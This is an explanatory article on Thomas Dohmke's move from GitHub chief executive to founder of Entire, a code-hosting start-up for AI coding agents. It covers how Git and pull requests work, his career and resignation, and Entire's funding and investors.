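# Thomas Dohmke's move from GitHub chief executive to founder of Entire

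## What are Git, GitHub, a pull request and a coding agent?

Thomas Dohmke became chief executive of GitHub, the largest service for storing and reviewing program code, in November 2021. In August 2025 he told his staff he would leave "to become a founder again", in a letter GitHub published on its blog the same day. His new company, Entire, launched publicly on 10 February 2026 and announced $60 million in seed funding, a start-up's first large round of investment, at a valuation of $300 million (Entire, 2026). On 26 October 2026 the company opened its own platform for hosting and reviewing code, which it pitched as an alternative to GitHub and designed for AI coding agents, systems that carry out programming tasks on instruction. Bishop reported in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* (2026) that the platform's Trails feature replaces GitHub's pull request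 and uses agents to score each change.

Both platforms are built on Git, a free program that records every change to a body of code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote it in 2005, and it is by far the most popular program of its kind, as Dohmke notes in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* (2026). Git keeps each project in a repository, a folder containing the project's files and their history. Several people can work on the same files without overwriting one another's changes, and they can restore the previous version if a change turns out badly.

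GitHub is a forge, a service that hosts Git repositories and adds review, permissions and automated checks. Following one small change from start to finish is the easiest way to see what Git does and what the forge adds.

### One change, from clone to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to lock a customer's account after five wrong passwords, but its code mistakenly locks the account only when the number of failures is greater than five. A thief therefore gets a sixth guess. Fixing this takes one added character, changing "failures > 5" to "failures >= 5".

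To fix this, a developer first clones the repository, which means copying it from the server to a laptop. The clone holds the full history as well as the current files, so the developer can look up who wrote the faulty line, and when, without using the network again. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison calls searching the history "effectively free" for this reason.

Next the developer creates a branch, a separate line of changes. The shop runs on the main branch, so changes on the new branch don't affect it yet. The developer corrects the line of code and makes a commit, a recorded set of changes. A commit includes the time, the author's name and a short message such as "Lock account on fifth failed login". Git also gives it an identifier, computed from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. Altering an old commit therefore changes the identifier of every later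 one.

So far, everything has happened on the laptop. To share the work, the developer pushes the branch, which sends its new commits to the server. Git compares identifiers on the laptop and the server and transfers only what the server lacks. One push can send a single commit or a week's worth.

On GitHub, the developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into another, usually the main one. Its page shows the old line beside the new one, and colleagues can comment there.

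The pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the code each time it changes. GitHub's version is called Actions. It typically starts a fresh machine, fetches the branch, builds the shop's software and runs the team's tests. In this case, an old test fails because it has the same mistake as the code had. It tries five wrong passwords and then the right one, and passes only if the sixth attempt succeeds. The developer corrects the test, then commits and pushes again. CI runs a second time, and everything passes.

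A colleague then reviews the two altered lines, agrees that the fix is correct, and asks whether other pages of the shop contain the same mistake. That question matters more than the fix, and no test would have led anyone to ask it. A team can set the forge to block merging until a colleague has approved the change and the CI run has passed.

Once the developer has both, they merge the branch, which adds its changes to the main branch. If someone else has edited the same line in the meantime, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to resolve it. Otherwise, Git combines the changes automatically. The other developers get the new commits the next time they update their clones.

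### A distributed program with a central host

Cloning, branching, committing, pushing and merging are functions of Git and do not require GitHub. They work between any two machines that can reach each other. The forge, in this case GitHub, provides the pull request, the approval rules and the automated checks.

Git is distributed by design, so every full clone is a complete repository with the same standing as the copy on the server. Two developers could send commits straight to each other without a server. If the server were lost, the team could restore the code and its history from any laptop with an up-to-date clone. Torvalds said in a 2007 talk that "if you're not distributed, you're not worth using", and GeekWire reports that Dohmke cited the line nearly twenty years later.

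Most teams nevertheless treat one copy, on one host, as the official one, mostly for convenience. Ten developers, each with a complete repository, still have to agree on which version customers get, and it is simpler to point to a single main branch than to negotiate. A single host also gives the team one place to enforce permissions and have CI watch for new commits. The forge stores pull request comments and approval records in its own database rather than in Git, so an ordinary clone of the repository does not include them.

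Git is distributed, but a team can still use a central host to work together. When the host is offline, developers can keep committing on their laptops, but they cannot open a pull request, start the usual checks or merge there until it is back online. Git does not require a particular host. Anyone can run a Git server, and a team can move its commits to another server with a few commands, though moving the discussions and approvals takes more work.

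The usual choice is GitHub, which Microsoft bought for $7.5 billion in 2018. By GitHub's count, more than 180 million developers use it. In the year to 30 September 2026, it recorded 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

### The same change with coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model tools. The program sends the model the developer's instruction and a list of available actions, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running the tests. The model replies with the action to take, and the program carries it out and sends back the result, which the model uses to produce its next reply. This loop continues until the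 model replies that the task is finished or the developer stops it. Developers call one such run, with all its prompts, replies and tool calls, a session.

Earlier coding assistants did much less than coding agents do. GitHub's Copilot began as a tool that completed the code a programmer was typing. By the time Dohmke resigned, it also included an agent that works alongside the programmer in the editor and another that works in the background. He listed both in his letter to GitHub staff.

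The developer might now type, "Accounts should lock after five failed logins, and at the moment it takes six. Fix it." The agent searches the repository for the login code. It may also read the latest commits, which Willison recommends doing at the start of a session to load recent work into the agent's context. It edits the line and runs the tests. The old test fails, so the agent corrects it and runs the tests again. Then it creates the commits, pushes the branch and opens a pull request.

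Many teams keep standing instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests, in a configuration file in the repository. An agent's work results in a pull request like any other, which a human reviewer can accept, adjust or reject, as Rojas explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. That figure covers only the agents GitHub could detect, and it is a share of pull requests rather than of code.

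An agent needs no supervision while it works, so a developer can start several at once. GitHub's Copilot app, for example, runs agents in parallel sessions across several repositories, as Constantin reported in *GitHub Universe* (2026).

Suppose the answer to the reviewer's question about the shop is that the same mistake appears in ten places, including the mobile app, the password reset page and the staff login. The developer starts ten agents and assigns each one a different place. Each agent works in its own clone and, like the developer earlier, needs two attempts to pass the tests.

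| Step | One developer, one fix | Ten agents, ten fixes | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 10 | Agent |
| Commit | 2 | 20 | Agent |
| Push | 2 | 20 | Agent |
| Pull request | 1 | 10 | Agent |
| CI run | 2 | 20 | Forge |
| Review | 1 | 10 | Person |
| Decision to merge | 1 | 10 | Person |

The last column applies to the ten fixes; for the single fix, the developer carried out the agents' steps by hand. Everything grows tenfold, but the steps differ in how they take the growth. The ten agents work at the same time, so their clones, pushes and CI runs reach the server within minutes of one another. Each CI run also fetches its own copy of the code, which adds twenty more downloads to the ten clones. (On a single laptop, agents can share one clone and keep separate working folders. Agents on separate cloud machines generally each need a copy.)

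Merging adds more CI runs because many teams require a branch to contain the latest state of the main branch before anyone merges it. Once the first of the ten fixes is merged, the other nine branches are out of date. If the team updates only the next branch in line each time, it needs nine more pushes and CI runs, bringing the total to 29 runs. If it updates every waiting branch after every merge, there are 45 extra runs (9 + 8 + ... + 1), for a total of 65. Branches will also conflict where two agents have edited the same shared file. In Willison's experience, agents can usually resolve these conflicts, and the tests then give some assurance that the combined code still works.

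The developer could also have set all ten agents on the original line and kept the best attempt. The team would then merge one pull request and close nine, but there would be just as many clones and pushes, and the first twenty CI runs would still happen. The number of merged changes is therefore a poor guide to the work a forge does. According to figures that Rojas relays, GitHub Actions ran 45.4 billion jobs in the year to September, or about 35 for every pull request merged. Some of those jobs were unrelated to pull requests, since teams also use Actions for scheduled tasks and software releases. One CI run also often consists of several jobs.

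Faster agents don't make review faster. If a colleague needs 15 minutes to review each pull request, ten take two and a half hours. A second reviewer would halve the wait, but the total work would stay the same. The login fixes are small, so a practised reviewer might need less time, but larger changes take longer. In the same GitHub data, about 87% of agents' pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. The reviewer also has to decide questions that passing tests don't settle, such as whether the staff login should follow the same rule as the customers' login.

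Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let administrators allow Copilot to approve pull requests, and these approvals count towards the number a team's rules require. The feature is still in public preview and is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If administrators leave it off, Copilot's reviews still assess whether a change is ready for approval, but that assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements, and a person has to approve the change.

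## How did Thomas Dohmke come to run GitHub, and why did he leave?

Dohmke came to GitHub through Microsoft, which bought his start-up four years before it bought GitHub. He ran GitHub for most of Copilot's first four years.

### From a school computer to HockeyApp

Dohmke grew up in East Berlin and first saw a computer when he was about eleven. He couldn't buy one, so he and a friend learned to program on the machine in their school's geography lab, as he recalled in a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. Loading a program required some BASIC, a simple language common on home computers at the time. After the Berlin Wall fell, he bought a Commodore 64 and later a PC. He also started a small company that wrote software for insurance agents, some of whom still worked on paper in the late 1990s.

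He studied computer engineering at the Technical University of Berlin, where he discovered Linux and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. He also holds a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Glasgow, which fits his early career better than his later one. AI Engineer's *Thomas Dohmke*, a conference biography, lists jobs at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, and he has said he worked on control systems for cars.

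Dohmke then moved into mobile apps, co-founding HockeyApp in 2011 and running it as chief executive from Stuttgart. Developers used it to send unfinished versions of a phone app to testers and collect their comments. When an app crashed, HockeyApp sent the developer a report to help find the fault. Microsoft (2014) announced on 11 December that it had bought the company. eWeek reported that neither side had disclosed the price. Microsoft planned to build HockeyApp into Application Insights, its service for monitoring applications in use.

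Dohmke moved to the United States with his family after the sale. At Microsoft he managed the team that built HockeyApp, its successor Visual Studio App Center, and several other tools for mobile developers, according to Neowin's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke is leaving Microsoft*.

### The purchase of GitHub

By 2018 he was a product manager working for Nat Friedman, who ran Microsoft's mobile developer tools and had himself sold a start-up, Xamarin, to the company two years earlier. Dohmke says Friedman had the idea of buying GitHub and worked out with a few of his staff how to pitch it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and the board. Microsoft announced the deal on 4 June 2018. Dohmke then became the "deal integration manager", coordinating legal, personnel, financial and engineering work across the company so that regulators could approve the purchase on time. The deal closed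 that October.

Other accounts make his part sound larger. In 2021, GitHub's executive page, *Our leadership*, credited him with leading the acquisition "through the deal phase to a successful close". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Names Dohmke CEO of Code-Sharing Platform GitHub* (2021) reported that Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, told employees Dohmke had led the process on the engineering side. These accounts are compatible if Friedman initiated the deal and Dohmke managed its execution, which is roughly what Dohmke described in the podcast.

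Dohmke joined GitHub in 2018, took over product in the summer of 2021 and became chief executive on 15 November of that year. He gave the 2018 date himself in a November 2021 message to staff, which GitHub published. The company's leadership page still listed him as vice president of strategic programs on 8 August 2021 and as chief product officer by 15 September. His LinkedIn profile roughly matches this, with about three years as vice president and four months as product chief, according to CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure*. Crouse (2025), in *GitHub CEO Steps Down From 'Ride of a Lifetime'*, wrongly dates his arrival to 2021, and ITPro's *What Thomas Dohmke's departure means for GitHub* wrongly has him start there as product chief.

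As vice president, he worked on making private repositories free for all developers and on the GitHub Archive Program, which preserves open-source code for the long term. He also handled GitHub's purchases of npm, which runs the main library of reusable JavaScript code; Dependabot, whose tool updates the outside code that a project relies on; and Semmle, whose software searches code for security holes. His job as product chief was much broader, but he held it only briefly before Friedman resigned.

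Friedman wrote in his farewell, also on GitHub's blog, that it was time to "go back to my startup roots". Dohmke would use almost the same phrase four years later. In his first message as incoming chief executive, Dohmke promised that GitHub would "continue to operate independently as a community, platform, and business".

Dohmke nevertheless started one level lower in Microsoft's hierarchy than Friedman had. Friedman had reported to Guthrie, an executive vice president, while Dohmke reported to Julia Liuson, whom Microsoft promoted to president of its developer division at the same time, as GeekWire noted.

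### GitHub under Dohmke

GitHub had 73 million developers when Dohmke took over and more than 150 million when he resigned. Guthrie put the number at 28 million when Microsoft bought the company, so it had grown by more than 30% a year under Friedman. Under Dohmke it grew by about 20% a year, from a much larger base. GitHub's annual revenue was running at $2 billion by 2024, according to Sequoia Capital, and Copilot accounted for more than 40% of the revenue growth.

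Use of the platform also rose. In a farewell letter that GitHub published, Dohmke wrote that by August 2025 teams were running GitHub Actions for 3 billion minutes a month, 64% more than a year earlier. GitHub also began letting customers store their data in the European Union and Australia, and obtained FedRAMP certification, which US government agencies require of cloud services.

Copilot's origins owe more to others than to Dohmke, though people often credit him with it, and Apiiro (2025), a security company that he later advised, called him "the driving force" behind it. In June 2020 some GitHub staff with early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, watched on a video call as a colleague, Oege de Moor, tested whether it could write code by typing in prompts. GitHub and OpenAI then tuned the model for programming. By August it could solve 92% of a set of coding exercises that GitHub's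 senior engineers had supplied, but only 52% of functions taken from real open-source projects, because working code seldom comes with as clear a specification as an exercise does.

GitHub introduced Copilot in June 2021, while Friedman was chief executive and Dohmke still ran strategic programs. The preview wrote about 25% of the Python code in files where programmers had switched it on. That was so high that GitHub's managers had the team recheck its measurements. In June 2022 Dohmke told an audience that the share had reached 40%, and he expected it to reach 80% within five years.

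Copilot expanded under Dohmke, from just over a million users in January 2023 to 20 million by the end of July 2025. Nadella told investors that 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used it, and that the number of large business customers had grown by 75% in a single quarter. GitHub had also introduced a free version during Dohmke's last year or so. He said "millions" had taken it up, but did not say how many of the 20 million users paid.

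The product also gained new kinds of features. Besides the agents, GitHub added automated code review and fixes, a chat assistant that could answer questions about code, and Spark, which builds a complete application from a description.

Copilot at first depended on OpenAI for its model. When Dohmke was asked in 2024 whether it was frightening to let another company build the "brain" of his product, he said no. He explained that GitHub had never made its own processors or built its own data centres, and that most of its software relied on open-source code other people had written. He regarded the model as one more layer to get from a partner.

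A company that thinks of models that way has little reason to use only one supplier, and by August 2025 Copilot also offered models from Anthropic and Google. Dohmke called Copilot Microsoft's first "multi-model" product. Anthropic and Google were also selling their own coding tools, so GitHub was buying a vital component from competitors.

### The resignation of 11 August 2025

Dohmke told staff by email on a Monday morning that he was leaving. The first report, Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), drew on that email and a memo from Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive who ran Microsoft's CoreAI division.

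He explained his departure in one sentence, writing that after more than a decade at Microsoft and GitHub, "my startup roots have begun tugging on me". He gave no details of the new venture, Singh noted in that day's Reuters report. He thanked Nadella and Liuson on LinkedIn, according to heise online's *Github CEO Thomas Dohmke steps down*. Most of his letter to staff lists GitHub's achievements, and none of it criticizes Microsoft. It mentions competition once, when he praises employees for their "grit and determination when challenged by the disruptors in our space".

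He also promised to stay through the end of 2025 to help guide the transition. The Stack's *Why Microsoft's decision to bury GitHub in its CoreAI group* took this to mean that he would keep his role until then, though he had not promised that. Apiiro called him the former chief executive on 24 November. AI Engineer's biography says he left in August, while PPC Land's *GitHub loses independence as Microsoft absorbs developer platform into CoreAI* reports that his transition ended in December, as planned. He may have given up the title well before he stopped work. GitHub's biography gives only the years, 2021 to 2025.

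Microsoft decided to divide the job rather than appoint a direct replacement. According to Parikh's memo, Liuson would oversee GitHub's revenue, engineering and support, and Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, would report to Asha Sharma, who led product for Microsoft's AI platform.

GitHub was already part of Microsoft's CoreAI division, despite several headlines that week about Microsoft moving it there. Microsoft had formed CoreAI in January 2025 by combining Liuson's developer division with teams that built AI infrastructure and tools. From then on, Dohmke reported to Liuson and Liuson to Parikh, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). Warren added a correction to The Verge's story, *GitHub just got less independent at Microsoft after CEO resignation*, the same day to clarify that GitHub was already in CoreAI.

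| Period | Head of GitHub | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to November 2021 | Friedman | Guthrie, head of Microsoft's cloud business |
| November 2021 to January 2025 | Dohmke | Liuson, head of the developer division |
| January to August 2025 | Dohmke | Liuson, who reported to Parikh at CoreAI |
| After Dohmke's resignation | No chief executive | Liuson for revenue, engineering and support; Sharma for product; both in CoreAI |

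### Did GitHub lose its independence that day?

When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, many developers feared that it would favour its own products on a platform they regarded as neutral. The two companies answered that GitHub would "operate independently and remain an open platform". The Stack wrote that this independence "formally ended" with Dohmke's announcement and that GitHub was now just another Microsoft product.

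GitHub's reporting line had been getting longer since 2021, so "formally" is too strong. Nadella's memo on the creation of CoreAI had already listed GitHub among the tools that Microsoft would build on Azure, its cloud service. GitHub's engineers were also working closely with the developer division, and in May 2025 they helped it release an open-source version of the Copilot extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

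Still, the August change did alter how GitHub was run. Until then, Dohmke could settle disagreements between GitHub's product managers and its engineers. Under the new structure, the two groups answered to different Microsoft executives, and nobody inside GitHub had authority over the whole company. At least on paper, this made it harder for anyone to put GitHub's interests ahead of those of the rest of CoreAI. In his memo, Parikh assured staff that GitHub's leaders would "continue to shape the path ahead".

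Dawn Sizer, who runs an IT consulting firm in Pennsylvania, welcomed the closer ties. She told CRN that the move was smart because it would lead developers to adopt more of Microsoft's products, which was roughly what critics feared.

### Reporters' theories about the motive

The news reports of the resignation don't show whether the reorganisation drove Dohmke out or Microsoft drew up the new structure only because he was leaving. PPC Land comes closest to asserting a cause, writing in 2026 that he "resigned as part of the restructuring", but it cited no document or witness, and neither his email nor Parikh's memo establishes it. The email and memo became public on the same day, so somebody at Microsoft must have known about the resignation in advance. The announcements would have looked the same whether Dohmke gave notice and Parikh then divided up his job, or Parikh planned to abolish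 the job and Dohmke then gave notice.

The earlier history slightly favours the version in which Dohmke moved first. In 2021, Friedman also left the chief executive job for his "startup roots", and Microsoft used the vacancy to place GitHub lower in the hierarchy. Nobody suggested then that the new reporting line had driven him away. Dohmke had accepted the job with Liuson as his manager and had worked under Parikh's division for about seven months. If losing independence bothered him, most of that loss had already happened by August. He may have found those seven months unpleasant, or known what was coming, but he was unlikely to complain in a farewell letter published on his employer's own blog.

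The other explanation offered was competition. Bloomberg's *GitHub CEO to leave Microsoft amid steep AI competition* (2025) placed the resignation in the context of a growing number of rival coding products from Google, Anthropic and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor code editor. Cursor was the most prominent. According to PPC Land, investors valued it at close to $10 billion in 2025, and its subscriptions were bringing in about $500 million a year. Dohmke discussed the competitive pressure at length on The Verge's Decoder podcast only days before he resigned. In another interview in June, he had acknowledged the challenge from Cursor but sounded confident about GitHub's position.

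Bloomberg did not claim that the competition made him leave, and Copilot's users rose from 20 million in July to 26 million by October. That growth is weak evidence about the contest with Cursor, because a free version can gain users while the customers who pay most go elsewhere. A rival's success could also have encouraged Dohmke by showing how quickly a new company could grow in a market that GitHub had opened up, though he has not given that as a reason.

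Dohmke said he was leaving to found a company, and unlike the other explanations, his is supported by what he did next. He introduced Entire six months after the announcement, and he had started companies twice before. The wish to found a company is therefore a credible motive, but he may have had others, since people leave to start companies whether or not they are happy with their employer.

### The role at Apiiro

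On 24 November 2025, between Dohmke's resignation and Entire's launch, Apiiro named him a strategic advisor. Apiiro sells software for finding and fixing security weaknesses in code, and the post was unrelated to the company he had left GitHub to found. In a headline that month, Business Insider called it "a new gig". Apiiro did not state his hours, pay or any shareholding in its announcement, and described no management duties.

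Business Insider's *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke has a new gig* reported that Dohmke would help Apiiro develop protections for AI-written code. Dohmke said he had met Apiiro's chief executive, Idan Plotnik, about three years earlier and liked his energy and the company's mission. Plotnik had also worked at Microsoft, as a security executive, and Apiiro had raised more than $100 million.

They were interested in the problem that coding agents often aren't given a company's rules. A company may, for instance, forbid certain outside code or require that customers' data never leave a particular system. An agent without those instructions can write code that works but breaks the rules. Apiiro analyses a customer's code, maps how its parts connect and marks the known risks on the map. It supplies the relevant parts of that map to the AI model before the model writes anything. Dohmke said in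 the announcement that this gave models "the missing context" they needed to produce secure code.

Apiiro supported its case by claiming that businesses using AI were shipping four times as much code with ten times the risk. Those figures warrant some caution because Apiiro sells a remedy for that risk.

Apiiro still described Dohmke as its strategic advisor on 7 March 2026, almost a month after Entire's launch, when its blog published *AI Is Writing the Code. Who's Securing It?*, Jung's (2026) write-up of an interview with him. He also sits on the supervisory board of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications group.

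## Who founded and funded Entire?

Dohmke began working on Entire in the second half of 2025. GeekWire reported that he left GitHub that August to do so, and Basis Set, one of Entire's investors, dates its seed investment to 2025 on its web page *Entire*. The company operated in secret until 10 February 2026, when Dohmke (2026) presented "our new company" in *Hello Entire World*. It gave no founding date at launch.

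Dohmke had promised to help GitHub through its transition until the end of 2025. If Basis Set's date is right, he secured at least part of the money before then. Accounts differ on when he stopped working at GitHub, so the two jobs may not have overlapped much.

### The unnamed co-founders

Sources differ on whether Dohmke founded Entire alone. Felicis, the venture capital firm that led the investment, gives him two titles in *The World's Next Developer Platform*. The photo caption reads "Co-Founder and CEO", while the text, by Felicis founder Senkut, calls him "founder and CEO" and mentions "globally distributed founders and engineers" on the team. In Madrona's *The AI Era's Developer Platform*, another investor recalls that Dohmke "and his co-founders" pitched the idea together. AI Engineer also calls him a co-founder. Basis Set lists him as the only founder, and most press reports mention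 no other founders.

Two firms that dealt with the team before investing refer to more than one founder, so Dohmke probably didn't start alone. Neither firm names any other founder. Entire's team page listed 42 people in early October 2026, and Dohmke was the only one with an executive title. Everyone else had a description such as "Engineering" or "Operations".

One of the engineers, Stefan Haubold, had founded HockeyApp with Dohmke and Michael Simmons, according to TechStackups' *Two GitHub Alumni Are Rebuilding Developer Tools for the AI Era*, which an AI model drafted and a person edited. The article describes Haubold only as a member of Entire's team, though his history with Dohmke makes him an obvious candidate for co-founder. The co-founders' identities remain unknown.

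### Sixty million dollars for how much of the company?

In a seed round, investors buy newly issued shares in a start-up, usually before it has much revenue or a finished product. If the company does well, it typically sells more shares in later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on.

The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It isn't cash the company holds, and it doesn't mean anyone offered to buy the whole company for that sum. It can include or exclude the newly invested money, and the size of the investors' stake depends on which figure is used.

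Suppose Entire had 80 million shares and sold investors 20 million new ones at $3 each. It would raise $60 million and end up with 100 million shares worth $300 million, of which the investors would own 20%. If it had instead started with 100 million shares, worth $300 million before the sale, the same 20 million new shares would give the investors about 16.7% of the 120 million total.

| | $300 million includes the new money | $300 million excludes the new money |
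|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $240 million | $300 million |
| Value after the round | $300 million | $360 million |
| New investors' share | 20% | 16.7% |

Entire announced the round "at $300 million valuation" without specifying whether that included the new investment. Bloomberg Law's *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders* (2026) and Axios' *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup* both reported that the round "values" the company at $300 million. That wording more naturally describes the company's value after the investment, so the investors' stake is more likely to be 20%, but neither outlet made this explicit. Dohmke, his co-founders and the staff presumably hold most of the rest.

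Even on the lower reading, investors valued Entire at $240 million, or $16 million for each of its 15 employees. The company had one newly released product, a free tool that records what coding agents do.

### The investors

Felicis led the round, and seven other funds joined it: Madrona, Microsoft's M12, Basis Set, 20VC, Cherry Ventures, Picus Capital and Global Founders Capital. The funds have not published how much each invested, though Madrona described its investment as "significant". Madrona was the first to commit, and it received the right to send an observer to board meetings. An observer can normally speak but not vote.

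The individual investors included Jerry Yang, co-founder of Yahoo; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator; and Olivier Pomel, chief executive of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, and Theo Browne of T3 Chat also invested. GeekWire called those two "developer community voices". Both can publicise Entire to the programmers it wants as users, and they now have a financial interest in its success.

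### Was it the largest seed round in developer tools?

Felicis called the round "the largest in developer tools history". Madrona and Basis Set repeated the claim in their announcements, and Entire repeated it in July. All four benefit from the claim, and Felicis published no ranking to support it. GeekWire attributed the claim to Felicis, while Waters (2026), in *Ex-GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke Unveils Entire*, more cautiously called the round "one of the largest early-stage financings" in the field.

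The few available comparisons are consistent with Entire's seed round being a record. GitButler, which GitHub co-founder Scott Chacon runs with two partners, raised $17 million in April 2026 in a Series A, the stage after seed. That was less than a third the size of Entire's round. /dev/agents, which is building an operating system for AI agents, came closer, with $56 million in total fundraising according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. Even if /dev/agents raised all of that in a single seed round, Entire's was $4 million larger.

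The claim also depends on which companies count as makers of developer tools. Companies that train their own coding models sell to the same programmers but need far more money for computing, and including them could change the ranking. The round can safely be called one of the largest, and it may be the largest, but so far the only sources for that are people who invested in it.

### What the investors said they were buying

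The investors were mostly backing Dohmke himself. Madrona, which had known him for more than a decade, called its investment "fundamentally a bet on Thomas and his vision". Soma Somasegar, now at Madrona, led Microsoft's purchase of HockeyApp, and another member of the firm had served with Dohmke on the board of Spice AI, a start-up. Madrona also valued his knowledge of other AI coding companies, including their profit margins, technical approaches and partnerships. Basis Set wrote in *Entire's $60M Seed and the Future of Agentic Development* (2026) that it, too, had known him for years.

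Dohmke's record at GitHub was the main evidence the investors offered, and some of them described it generously. Madrona credited him with growing Copilot into "a multi-billion dollar business". All of GitHub was taking in only about $2 billion a year, so unless Copilot's sales had since risen sharply, Madrona must have meant the business's value, not its annual revenue. Senkut wrote that Copilot had more than 4.7 million paying subscribers, a figure missing from Dohmke's last months at GitHub. That means most of Copilot's 20 million users weren't paying for it.

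The investors were also buying a chance at GitHub's position. Entire planned to build a new store for code and its history, a shared memory for agents, and a new interface for people, and several investors expected the combination to displace what developers use now. Madrona wrote that GitHub "is quickly becoming a legacy platform". It acknowledged GitHub's main defence, that developers go where other developers and their repositories already are, but answered that Entire would work with GitHub from the start, so nobody had to move their code to try it.

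Cherry Ventures gave different reasons in *The Fourth Generation of Version Control*, which it published after Entire's July launch. It argued that a regulated company must be able to explain why its software changed, and that agents leave no such explanation unless somebody builds a system to capture it. It also saw a market among banks, defence contractors and hospitals that don't want to depend on an American host, and said GitHub couldn't serve them because of its architecture.

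That last argument is weaker than Cherry Ventures made it sound, because under Dohmke GitHub had already begun letting customers keep data in the European Union and Australia. The worry about American law remains, but Entire doesn't obviously escape it. Basis Set lists Entire's location as Seattle, so a European bank that distrusts an American host would have similar grounds to distrust Entire, at least while Entire runs the servers. Entire plans to release its hosting software as open source. If customers can then run it themselves, the argument becomes much stronger.

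### Why did Microsoft's fund back a rival to GitHub?

GitHub's owner, Microsoft, holds a stake in Entire, a company that set out to replace GitHub, through its venture capital arm, M12. Holmes pointed out the connection on launch day in *GitHub’s Ex-CEO Bets On a Future in Which Humans No Longer Look*.

The conflict was less visible in February than it later became. Entire's first tool added records to repositories that could stay on GitHub. *Entire Dispatch 0x0005* (Marvin, 2026) announced that the company had extended the tool to GitHub's own Copilot command-line agent in March. At that stage, Entire made Microsoft's products slightly more useful. Dohmke told Axios that he was not training models, building agents, or trying to compete directly with products such as Claude Code and Codex.

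He did not say the same about GitHub. In that interview he said developers and agents would be able to "host their code" with Entire, which is GitHub's core business. Madrona wrote of an ambition "to supersede GitHub". In Entire's press release, Yang predicted "a new home for the world's open-source community", a few lines below a statement from Michelle Gonzalez, the head of M12. So M12 very probably knew it was backing a future competitor to GitHub.

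Gonzalez said in her statement that developer platforms "have always evolved in generational waves" and that Entire was designing one from first principles. She didn't mention GitHub, so what Microsoft gains from the deal has to be inferred. M12 may simply have expected the shares to rise. The stake also connects Microsoft to a company working on a problem GitHub shares, and perhaps gives it a better view of Entire's progress, though neither side has disclosed what information M12 receives.

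A third possibility is that Microsoft invested as insurance, so that if Entire takes customers from GitHub, Microsoft recovers part of the loss through its shares in Entire. This is a poor explanation on its own, because a small stake could earn M12 a large return and still do almost nothing to protect Microsoft. If M12 supplied $10 million of the $60 million, for example, it would own about 3.3% of the company. Entire would have to be worth $225 billion for that stake to match the $7.5 billion Microsoft paid for GitHub, and later funding rounds would shrink M12's percentage.

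M12's investment doesn't show that Microsoft controls Entire, because all the new investors together hold at most about a fifth of the company, and M12 holds only part of that. Entire still listed M12 among its backers in early October, three weeks before it opened the rival platform.

### Staff, revenue and later funding

Entire had 15 employees at launch and wanted "over 30 engineers and hundreds of agents". In mid-March, 25 staff met to work together for a week in Melbourne, Seattle and Lisbon. TechStackups counted 27 that spring. On 8 July, Entire (2026) said it had more than 40 people in nine countries and planned to reach 60 by the end of the year.

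Hiring seems to have slowed after that. The October team page listed 42 people, barely more than in July, which left 18 to hire in under three months. A team page can lag behind actual hiring, though. Of the 42, 29 worked in engineering or design engineering, including one intern, so Entire had nearly met its February target for engineers. Four worked in developer relations, teaching programmers to use the product and persuading them to adopt it. Only one had a title that referred to bringing the product to market. This mix suggests Entire was still focused on building the product and attracting users rather than on selling.

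Entire's backers valued the company on what it might become. It reported no revenue in its February or July announcements, and the investors who explained why they invested did not mention any.

Entire had not announced more funding by late October. On the day before the platform opened, its newsroom listed only the February and July releases, and its company page still referred to a single $60 million investment. The company may not have needed more money. Assuming each employee cost $300,000 a year, a staff of 60 would cost $18 million a year, which the seed money would cover for a little over three years. Server costs would shorten that period, especially because Entire invites agents to copy code from its platform all day.

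## Why did Dohmke say coding agents need a new platform?

Dohmke argued that programmers' tools were designed for code written by people, and that agents now write more code, faster, than those tools can handle. He made this argument between February and October 2026, mostly in announcements for Entire, which needed customers. A reader can accept some of the argument's four claims and reject others.

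### The four claims

Dohmke's best-known claim is that agents write more code than people can review. In his launch announcement of 10 February 2026, he wrote that agents were producing code "faster than any human can reasonably understand". He told Axios the same day that developers soon "won't look at the code anymore". The Information reported that Peter Steinberger, who created the popular AI agent OpenClaw, had said he didn't look at much of the AI-written code he used to build it. Dohmke thought this could soon be normal for most people developing applications.

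In October he extended the argument to the pull request page. He wrote that when coding agents and review agents comment on one another's work, the page turns into a log that only agents read. Cornelißen (2026) summarised his point in *Entire öffnet Forge*, writing that the person who has to decide on the merge finds nothing useful there.

Dohmke also argued that saving only the code loses the reasons behind it. An agent's prompts and decisions disappear when the session closes, and he wrote in February that Git "preserves what changed, but nothing about why". Later agents repeat old mistakes and use more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. On 6 July Dohmke called session logs "the most important artifact in software development". Cherry Ventures quotes him ranking them second, presumably behind the code.

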